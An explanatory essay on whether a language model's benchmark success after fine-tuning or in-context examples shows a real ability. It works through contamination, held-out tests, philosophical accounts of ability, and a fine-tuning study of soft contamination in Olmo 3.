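# Whether success after training or prompting shows that a model has an ability

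## Why a high score does not by itself show an ability

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers judge these models mainly by *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions, in subjects such as arithmetic, law or programming, with a rule for marking the answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) notes that researchers often report benchmark scores as though they were general capabilities. But a score records success on particular questions, while an *ability*, which many papers call a capability, is a disposition to succeed reliably across a class of tasks. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what such a disposition is. Inferring an ability from a score requires extra assumptions, which are harder to justify when developers have trained the model on questions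 like those in the test, or when the prompt (the text that a user gives the model) contains worked examples.

### Training, fine-tuning and in-context learning

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, which are often billions of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word-piece with the one that follows, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. A very large number of these steps produces a *base model*, which predicts text and has had no further training for particular uses. Nobody writes a rule for addition into it. Any routine it has for adding numbers formed because it helped to predict text with sums in it. Such routines can appear quite suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites early results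 on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a base model on ten thousand sums, or on a collection of instructions with good replies. This changes the model's weights, and the change persists in every later use of that model.

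In *in-context learning*, the user puts solved examples (*exemplars*) in the prompt, and the model does the task from them. This does not change the model's weights, so a new prompt without the exemplars starts from the same weights as before. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" and a blank. They describe training as a slow outer loop that runs over many documents, and in-context learning as a fast inner loop within a single document. They add that a plain instruction sometimes works nearly as well as exemplars, so exemplars may only indicate which familiar task the user wants.

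### The inference and its gaps

The reasoning from a score to an ability runs as follows:

1. The model answers nearly all the questions in a test correctly.
2. The questions are a sample that stands for a whole class of tasks.
3. Therefore the model has the ability that the class requires.

A high test score usually shows that a person has an ability, but this inference relies on assumptions that are not safe to make about a language model. When a child gets twenty sums right, a teacher concludes that the child can add. The teacher assumes that the child has not memorised the answer sheet, and that a child who can add figures on paper can also add apples. Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the validity of a test depends partly on who takes it. Developers train models on vast collections of text,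 which may include the test questions or close equivalents. This is called *contamination*, and when it happens the score may measure recall of the answers. Researchers have measured how much contamination raises scores.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, split the inference into smaller ones, each with its own conditions. They begin with *generalization*, the move from a model's error on the test to its error on all questions of the same kind. For a model $f$ and $n$ test questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the error on the test is

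$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the marking rule, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)$, the average over the whole population of such questions. The test error is a good estimate of it if the test questions are independent of the model, if they are random draws from that one population, and if there are enough of them.

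In *extrapolation*, we then infer that the result on one test would hold on other relevant tests that differ in wording, data or marking rule. This needs evidence that performance holds up under those changes. In *conceptualization*, we infer from the result how well the model does the task as people ordinarily understand it. This depends on an argument that the questions capture what matters in the task.

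Test designers often leave these conditions unexamined. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 12.3% drew their questions solely from data that was already at hand. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it measured. One of the paper's examples is AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. The setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score on AIME is poor evidence of how well a model calculates with larger numbers, even if it has never seen the questions.

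### Three systems that score 100%

There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another (90 choices for each number). Suppose a tester draws 200 of them at random, prints them all in the form "47 + 38 =", and gives the test to three systems, each of which scores 100%.

- The *answer-storing system* had the 200 questions and their answers in its training data and retained them as a list. For any other sum it outputs a guess.
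- The *format-bound system* takes the digits in the first two positions of the line and those in the sixth and seventh, adds the two numbers, and prints the total. It is right on all 8,100 sums, provided that they come in this layout.
- The *general system* extracts the numbers from whatever wording they come in and adds them, however many there are and however long.

If the questions are independent of the system, 200 right answers out of 200 are strong evidence of a high success rate, because a system with a true success rate below 98.5% would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. That calculation holds for the format-bound system and the general one, but not for the answer-storing system, whose true success rate is about 2.5% (200 in 8,100), not counting lucky guesses. A longer test would not help if the extra questions came from the same leaked list.

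A *held-out example* exposes the answer-storing system. It is a test question that was not in the training data, although other questions of the same kind may have been. Suppose that 52 + 29 was held out. If the sum is printed in the usual layout, the answer-storing system gets it wrong, while the format-bound and general systems get it right. This test would not work with two-digit sums if a system had stored all 8,100 answers, because no sum would be left to hold out. The tester would have to use longer numbers.

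To tell the format-bound system from the general one, the tester has to change the form of the question, for example by asking, "Ana has 52 stamps and buys 29 more. How many does she have now?" If training contained sums only in the printed layout, this word problem is a *held-out task*, meaning that the whole kind of task was absent from training, not just the particular question. How finely to divide tasks into kinds is partly a choice. Testers might disagree about whether three-digit sums are a new kind of task or new questions of the old kind, so it helps to state exactly which features of the question have changed.

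| Test | Answer-storing | Format-bound | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 200 sums | passes | passes | passes |
| New two-digit sums in the same layout (held-out examples) | fails | passes | passes |
| New sums as word problems (held-out task) | fails | fails | passes |

Both the answer-storing system and the format-bound system fail the word problems, so the tester also needs the middle row to tell them apart.

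### Real models are less tidy

Researchers studying arithmetic make much the same distinctions. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of the internal workings of language models, distinguishes between general strategies, superficial heuristics and memorised training examples. Experiments have found all three, sometimes in the same network.

In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a model on 3,000 problems in a number system with seven elements. It scored 100% on the training problems but lower on held-out problems that depended on the rule that a + b equals b + a. With between 10,000 and 20,000 training problems, it scored above 99% on the held-out problems too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a 2023 experiment on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network first memorised its training sums, then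 learned a general algorithm, and finally lost the memorised answers, a change that a test using only the training sums could not have revealed.

The real case closest to the format-bound system appears in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025). Language models write a total from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The models in this study coped by looking one column ahead for a carry. With two numbers, that is nearly always enough, because the next column leaves the carry uncertain only when its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. With three numbers, the carry can be as large as 2, and the share of uncertain columns doubles. The models added two numbers with high accuracy but failed on longer lists.

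What makes a procedure for addition general is the range of sums it gets right, so it need not resemble the one taught in schools. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests that a model that adds arbitrary numbers correctly is probably using something like the human algorithm. But in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the models they studied represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotation, somewhat like adding hours on a clock.

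Failure on a further test also needs interpretation. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition programs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original method, and programs did 11% to 14% worse on it. Fitting programs too closely to the old test could cause such a drop, but Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate programs, and that Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of photographs.

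Changing a task's format can also add a new difficulty. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) kept the addition but replaced the digits and signs with arbitrary symbols, which the prompt listed in a table. In one prompt, the words "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. The study tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, which have no built-in chain of reasoning before they answer, always treated the line as a sum. o1 and DeepSeek r1, which do have one, sometimes answered the question about France or became muddled. A model that answers "Paris" has failed to treat the line as a sum, but it may still be able to add the numbers.

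Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, searched three Llama models for the cause of such failures. They posed the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a small set of neurons (the model's basic computing units) that contributed to the answer in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The successful run had already reached the right answer, so part of the improvement may come from copying the answer itself. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to conclude from a failed word problem that the model has no procedure for adding.

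### Before the training, now, and with exemplars

People also use a single score to answer three questions: what the model could do before training, what it can do now, and what it can do only when given examples in the prompt. In another invented example, a base model gets 20% of two-digit sums right when the prompt contains only the question, and 85% when five solved sums come first. After fine-tuning on other sums, it gets 100% right when given only the question.

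The 100% is evidence of what the fine-tuned model can do now, subject to the gaps already described, but not of what the base model could do. Fine-tuning may have given the model a procedure it lacked (*teaching*) or brought out one it already had (*elicitation*), and either could produce a perfect score. Finding out what the model could do before fine-tuning requires testing the base model. Its 20% on bare questions would be misleading alone, because it scored 85% with exemplars, but the 85% is a poor guide for someone who will use it without exemplars.

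Models can score much higher with examples in the prompt than without them. Berti and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues, who tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. Berti and colleagues doubt that the finding still applies to the much stronger models that came later, which is a reason to report the model and the prompt with any such score.

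Which question matters depends on the purpose. A firm that plans to use the fine-tuned model for its accounts needs to know how well that model now does the firm's own kind of calculations, but not where the skill came from. A researcher comparing two base models needs to know what each could do before fine-tuning.

An ability that comes from training can still be real, since all of a language model's abilities come from training of some sort. The general system in the example might have learned its procedure from fine-tuning on sums, and it would still solve the word problem. A model's practice on sums is a reason to test it on held-out questions, which it may or may not answer correctly. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), researchers trained a small network to add whole numbers and fully verified how it did so. They then inserted it into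 a larger untrained model and trained the combination on both addition and subtraction. The combined model made extensive use of the original addition circuits for both.

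## What it means for a model to have an ability

Suppose a base model is asked to translate sentences from a rare language into English and gets 3% of them right, but gets 70% of new sentences right when the prompt begins with 50 example sentences and their English translations. Two people could accept both scores and still disagree about whether the model can translate the language, because they have different ideas of what an ability is.

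Philosophers often approach abilities through simpler *dispositions*, such as fragility and solubility. A fragile thing is disposed to break when struck (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), even if nobody ever strikes it. Abilities look similar, with trying in place of striking. On the *conditional analysis*, a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. On a newer version, having an ability means being disposed to succeed when trying. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this version shares some of the conditional analysis's problems.

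### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis of ability to machines. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. They explain the idea with an imaginary man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so the ability requires success over a range of vases. Kevin could have the ability and still fail in a badly lit room. A perfect record would not prove that he has it, because he might have memorised these particular vases or be picking out the worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries.

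A model can give a right answer without doing the task. Harding and Sharadin imagine a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has only followed the instruction. They therefore count a success only if the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at the task. This is all they mean by *trying*, which does not require a will or an intention.

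Their test for trying is whether the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A model that is adding will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt tells the model to output 57, the answer stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model is not trying to add. A model can also try and fail, for instance by responding to the right numbers but getting the carries wrong.

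In full, a model can do X if there is at least one set of *background conditions* under which it reliably succeeds on the questions where it tries. For given conditions $B$, the rate of genuine successes is a product:

$$P(\text{tries and succeeds}\mid B) = P(\text{tries}\mid B)\times P(\text{succeeds}\mid \text{tries}, B).$$

The definition concerns only the last factor. In the translation example, the 3% score could mean that the model attempts to translate only 4% of the sentences, continuing the foreign text for the rest, and gets 75% of its attempts right. Or it could mean that the model attempts every sentence and nearly always fails. To distinguish these cases, Harding and Sharadin would mark only the outputs that pass the test for trying. They add that the evidence is weaker when the model attempts few questions. With 200 sentences, an attempt rate of 4% leaves only eight to mark.

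They give no figure for "reliably", because the threshold depends on the ability. For hate speech, a single instance may be enough to cause concern.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights, which stay fixed. Everything else is a background condition, including the prompt, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the pieces a model processes) and the rule for choosing each next piece. A tester may look for the combination of these conditions that suits the model best, and should do so separately for each model in a comparison. If the question is what a product can do for its customers, the tester also holds fixed everything the customers cannot change.

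On this account, examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while a prompt that elicits step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Neither changes the model, so both test what it can already do. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model. The new model's success is still indirect evidence about the old one if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They also argue that training on human ratings usually makes a model less likely to attempt hate speech but leaves the ability in place, since unusual prompts can still bring it out.

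Suppose, though, that such training worked perfectly and no prompt ever got the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Philosophers have long raised such cases against the conditional analysis. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment, which requires that there be something the model is reasonably likely to do and that would amount to producing hate speech if the model tried to do it.

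A bigger problem for the translation example is that one favourable set of conditions is enough for a model to have the ability, and a prompt may contain much of what the task requires. Harding and Sharadin can exclude a prompt that contains the answers, because a model that repeats them is not attempting the task, but a prompt that contains a grammar and a dictionary is harder to exclude, because a model that uses them is translating.

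*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, instead counts an ability as present if the model's mean score over a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. If one prompt in ten contains the 50 exemplars, the model's average in translation is 9.7%, and if nine in ten do, it is 63.3%. Whether the model counts as having the ability therefore depends on which prompts the tester regards as normal. The paper calls an ability *latent* if prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need training to acquire it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also uses a threshold, but applies it to the chance of solving a given problem within a computing budget.

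### Whether training disqualifies an ability

None of these definitions mentions where a success came from, though some researchers think this matters. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) lists several meanings of "emergent", including a property that a model shows without being explicitly trained to. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites studies that use the word in this sense for numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. A stronger view is that only abilities of this kind belong to the model itself, and that success at anything else merely reflects the training. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a closely related argument, that a model is not really reasoning because its training text contained many similar problems.

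*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers who know a task in advance can raise a system's score with more training data or built-in knowledge, without improving its ability to generalise.

But "not trained for" is hard to define. If it means that the training data contained nothing relevant, then *Key Claims* found no evidence in 2023 that any ability qualified, because researchers had no way to trace an output to the text it depended on. If it means only that the developers were unaware of the relevant data, then whether a model has an ability depends on what its developers know. For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves. Under the second definition, this ability would no longer count as the model's own once the developers noticed how many chess games are on the web.

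An ability can be learned, which answers the more basic objection that a network learned everything it does. Most human skills are learned too, and a nurse can take blood even though a hospital taught her how. Krakauer and colleagues class language models with brains and economies as "knowledge-in" systems, which draw their structure from a complex environment. They also separate ability from intelligence. A calculator is capable, even though engineers designed all its functions. They would not call it intelligent, because it cannot draw analogies between those functions or adapt them to new uses. Someone can therefore doubt that a heavily trained model is intelligent without denying that it has abilities.

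Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a model's training history discredits the claim that it has an ability only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from ability, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is the better explanation. They think the two often do not compete. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logical task, so training on such text could teach a model to reason. It could also fail to, so the training alone does not show whether the model can reason. They accept that the explanations compete in some cases. If a model reports conscious experiences, the human reports in its training text may be enough to explain this. Similarly, if a model has stored the answers to a leaked test, those answers explain its success without any ability to work them out.

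How a model came to succeed can therefore be evidence of how far the success will extend, even if it isn't part of what an ability is. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a general procedure for some task or only narrow routines. Without training on this kind of test, the model would have a 90% chance of passing if it had a general procedure and a 5% chance if it had only narrow routines. A pass then raises the probability of a general procedure from 50% to about 95%. After heavy training on this kind of test, the chances might be 95% and 90%, and a pass raises the probability only to about 51%. The tester then needs a different test that a model with only narrow routines would probably fail even after the training. If the model passes enough of these tests, its history matters much less.

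A model's training history still matters somewhat, because the tester has to know what was in the training data to judge whether a test really differs from it. Grzankowski and colleagues note that it is unclear how different a test must be, though changing the characters' names in a familiar puzzle may well be too little. *Key Claims* cites a 2021 study of three popular question-answering benchmarks, which found that about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training set.

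### Competence and performance

A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction when they compare people with machines, as psychologists already do when they compare infants with adults or one species with another.

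Infants drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but perhaps they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists tested them with puppet shows instead, and the infants looked longer at objects that floated without support. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

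Firestone draws three guidelines for fair comparison from research on image recognition:

- *Give the machine human limits.* Changes too small for people to see can make a program misclassify a photograph. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still work on programs fitted with a model of the human retina. The altered cats then looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
- *Give people the machine's limits.* Some programs label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from labels available to the program, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
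- *Fit the task to each.* People's accuracy drops abruptly when a fragment of a photograph becomes too small, while that of programs seemed to fall gradually. But the researchers had chosen the fragments to suit people. With fragments chosen to suit the programs, the programs showed the same abrupt drop.

Some differences remain after such adjustments. In 2018 Kim and colleagues tested nine image-recognition networks, and all of them did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People learned one of the problems from six examples, but the best network was still not significantly above chance on it after a million examples. Firestone took this as evidence of a real gap in those networks.

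A language model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. For example, a model may process "strawberry" as three chunks of text, so Grzankowski and colleagues compare its difficulty in counting the r's to a limit of perception. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. It describes testing a model's grammar either by asking whether a sentence is grammatical or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to two sentences that differ in one feature. A model might do badly on the first test because it is poor at answering questions about sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar case with a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can track a character's mistaken belief. A base model may be unable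 to answer in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to possible continuations.

This kind of reasoning could excuse any failure. Anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should therefore identify the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it, as the psychologists did with the infants. The same standard should apply to people's errors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from a network while ignoring the mistakes people make.

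### Which object has the ability

An ability might belong to the base model, a fine-tuned version of it, or a model together with its prompt, and these can differ in what they can do. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of the model as largely a matter of convention, and suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays the same in every evaluation. If a company put the same 50 examples before every customer's request, it could reasonably treat the model and the examples as one system that translates 70% of sentences. The combination can also lack an ability that the model has. A product with a perfect hate speech filter cannot produce hate speech, although the model inside it can.

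It is less clear whether the base model itself can translate the rare language, and on some accounts the answer depends on its training text. If the language was *familiar*, the model had seen plenty of it, and the exemplars mostly show what the user wants. If it was *unfamiliar*, the model had seen almost none of it and has to learn from the exemplars. Suppose the scores are 3% and 70% in both cases.

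| What the account requires | Familiar language | Unfamiliar language |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable success when trying, under some conditions (Harding and Sharadin) | Can translate | Can translate |
| A high average over prompts (*The Master Key Hypothesis*) | Latent, unless exemplars are common in prompts | Latent, unless exemplars are common in prompts |
| No relevant material in the training data | Not the model's own ability | The model's own ability |
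| Competence before the prompt | Can translate, but the bare prompt hid it | Could not translate until the exemplars taught it |

Harding and Sharadin's definition gives the same answer for both languages because it requires only one good prompt. Their test for trying is hard to apply to translation, since almost any change to a sentence changes the correct translation. A tester could still reorder the exemplars or reword the request and check whether the translations keep their meaning.

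If an ability must not depend on the training data at all, translation counts as the model's own ability only for the language it had learned least about beforehand. A looser version would require only that nobody explicitly trained the model to translate the language, which could be true of both. Berti and colleagues describe in-context learning this way, as performing tasks without explicit training for them. But if a developer fine-tunes the model on the same 50 pairs instead of putting them in the prompt, the ability no longer counts as the model's own, even on the looser version. Yet the model received the same information and may translate just as well. Harding and Sharadin would say that the fine-tuned model can translate, and would treat the small amount of fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the base model could too.

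The distinction between competence and performance separates the two languages in a more useful way. Firestone contrasts slips of the tongue, which people make despite knowing the language, with English speakers' failure to understand Mandarin, which they don't know. The exemplars elicit an ability in the familiar language by removing an obstacle, but teach the unfamiliar one by supplying missing knowledge, and researchers can try to measure in bits how much they supplied. The scores of 3% and 70% do not show whether the exemplars elicited or taught, but the vocabulary can help. Fifty ten-word sentences contain at most 500 different words. If the model correctly translates sentences made up mostly of other words, much of what it knows about the language must have come from its training.

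## Training on half a benchmark and testing on the rest

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check which test questions it contains. But the developers of Olmo 3 published the data from every stage of its training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched that data for questions from well-known benchmarks. It also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, then measured its accuracy on the other half and on a related benchmark.

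### Searching the training data

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by looking for shared strings of text. A typical filter discards any document that shares 13 consecutive words or word-pieces with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues checked what the developers of nine models disclosed about this step. Every method the developers named compared strings. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned comparing meanings, and it gave no details.

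String filters miss *semantic duplicates*, which are training items with the same content as a test question but different wording. The paper calls training on them *soft contamination*. To find them, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

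$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts have little in common. The researchers embedded all the data from the later stages of training, including about two million prompts with replies. They also embedded a 1% sample of the far larger dataset used to train the base model. For each test question, they took the most similar training items, and another language model judged whether the question and each item amounted to the same task.

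They searched this way for two programming benchmarks: MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces, a set of problems from programming contests. Every MBPP exercise and 76% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate among the 100 most similar training items. When only the most similar item was counted, the figures fell to 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces. A search of the full training data would probably find more duplicates.

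Similarity alone doesn't reliably identify duplicates. Pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were almost never duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were. A filter with a fixed threshold would therefore either miss duplicates or discard harmless text. The judging model also made mistakes. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, it missed about 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

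The 76% and 100% are also easy to misread as shares of leaked questions. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the duplicates by type and found that only 15% of those for CodeForces and 2% of those for MBPP were nearly word-for-word copies. The largest group, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP, had a different problem statement but could be solved with the same algorithm. One MBPP exercise asks for the greatest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The problems are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. Still, most teachers would say that a student who solved the first after practising the second had learned something. A match can also give a wrong answer. The match for an exercise on the volume of a sphere is a C function that divides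 4 by 3 as whole numbers, gets 1, and so returns the wrong volume.

ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for instance, who lives in which house and owns which pet. One dataset that Olmo 3's developers used for reinforcement learning also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles with their solutions, and of about 70% of those with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage of training. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, though other material in the same stage could have contributed. Olmo 3 still failed about two thirds of the puzzles after training on about half of them.

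*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that a model can forget even test questions that occurred 144 times in its training data if it trains on enough other text. The amount needed is more than five times what the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline, recommends for a model of that size. Finding a test question in the training data therefore does not show how much the question raised the score, and measuring the effect takes a training experiment.

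### Half of the murder mysteries

For their main experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues chose MuSR, a benchmark with no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. It contains 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A program generates a plan of facts for each story, with branches for means, motive, opportunity and suspicious behaviour, and a language model then turns the plan into a long narrative.

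The researchers split the mysteries into two halves of 125. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote step-by-step solutions for one half, and the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on those stories and solutions. Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half it had trained on (the *seen* half) and to 87.3% on the *unseen* half.

Memorising the 125 solutions cannot explain this result, because a model that had done only that would have stayed near 66% on the unseen half. The fine-tuned model therefore passes a held-out-example test almost perfectly. It did nearly as well when the researchers replaced the original stories with new ones that a language model wrote from the same plans, and when they also changed all the facts about the innocent suspect.

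The related benchmark, TrueDetective, also consists of detective mysteries, but people wrote them as puzzles for other people. Olmo 3 showed no gain on it, scoring 28.3% before the fine-tuning and 27.7% afterwards. This is a held-out-task test, because the fine-tuning included nothing from TrueDetective or any similar collection. The result is consistent with a model that depends on how MuSR's program constructs a mystery, much as the format-bound system in the addition example depended on the printed layout. A model that had learned to check each suspect for a means, a motive and an opportunity could do well on any story from that program, but the same checklist might be useless for a puzzle with a hidden trick. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalization* for this pattern of improvement on new questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

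Two further results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to MuSR left accuracy between 65% and 69%, so practice on loosely similar material was not enough. Olmo 3's accuracy after fine-tuning also depended on which model had written the solutions. It reached about 86% or 87% with solutions from Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR, and about 82% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. Olmo 3 may have learned each teacher's way of working through these particular stories.

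The model can still solve most MuSR mysteries, including ones it has never seen, so the TrueDetective score is evidence only against the claim that it has become better at solving mysteries in general. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that narrow abilities may be enough in practice, because developers may aim to train on every common task, and a model trained that way could be very useful even if it generalised only shallowly.

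### Results that do not fit

The researchers repeated the experiment with ZebraLogic and MBPP, and the results were less clear. The table shows the change in accuracy from before fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning material | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 (TrueDetective) |
| MuSR, new stories from the same plans | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 (TrueDetective) |
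| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 (ARC Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 (ARC Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases with clues reordered and categories replaced | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 (ARC Challenge) |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 (HumanEval) |
| MBPP, alternative solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 (HumanEval) |

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems produced a model close to the answer-storing system, with a large gain in accuracy on the seen half and almost none on the unseen half. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems instead raised accuracy by similar amounts on both halves, and by even more on HumanEval, a different set of Python exercises.

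The way the researchers made these duplicates may explain the rise. They asked Opus 4.5 for several solutions to each exercise that differed in structure, with a comment above each line describing what it did. Varied, annotated code could teach a model something about programming in general, or just get it into the habit of planning each line before writing it. The rise might also be partly luck. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the increase is about 2.2 times its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. The study made 14 comparisons of this kind, and chance alone would produce at least one change that large in roughly a third of such studies.

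Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles made hardly any difference, although the paraphrases preserved the logic of the originals exactly. When the researchers also reordered the clues and replaced the categories (colours with shapes, for example), accuracy fell. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles, and the teacher's solutions to them, too different in form from the test. The results for exact copies are also hard to interpret, because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The flat score on ARC Challenge is weak evidence about transfer, because that benchmark consists of school science questions, and a model could become far better at logic puzzles without knowing any more science.

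Soft contamination does not always raise scores, and the gains it does produce are not always narrow. MuSR is the study's clearest case of shallow generalization, and the only one of the three benchmarks where both exact copies and semantic duplicates produced it.

### A more realistic amount of contamination

In the experiments above, the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of benchmark questions or their duplicates, but real training data are mostly about other things. To estimate how often duplicates occur in real training data, Spiesberger and colleagues returned to the MBPP search. About 40% of the 0.1% of training items most similar to a given exercise were duplicates, which gives a rate of 0.001 × 0.4, or about 4 in every 10,000 items.

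They applied this rate to MuSR. They started with 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. A second version of the data had four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a clean version had neither. They fine-tuned three base models for ten *epochs*, or passes through the data. The table gives the accuracy on the seen and unseen halves.

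| Model | Clean data (seen / unseen) | Semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Exact copies (seen / unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.5% / 51.0% | 69.4% / 62.4% | 75.5% / 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.4% / 59.0% | 73.6% / 68.9% | 99.2% / 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3% / 63.3% | 77.6% / 74.7% | 100.0% / 75.0% |

In all three models, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points over clean data. With exact copies, the two Qwen models memorised the seen half almost completely but also improved on the unseen half. A model can evidently memorise answers and learn a more general routine at the same time, so a perfect score on seen questions does not rule out that it has learned such a routine.

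Olmo's result is the weakest. After five epochs, its contaminated and clean versions were level on the unseen half, and about half of the later gap came from the clean version getting worse. On TrueDetective, Olmo's score again stayed flat, but Qwen3-8B improved modestly after training on the semantic duplicates.

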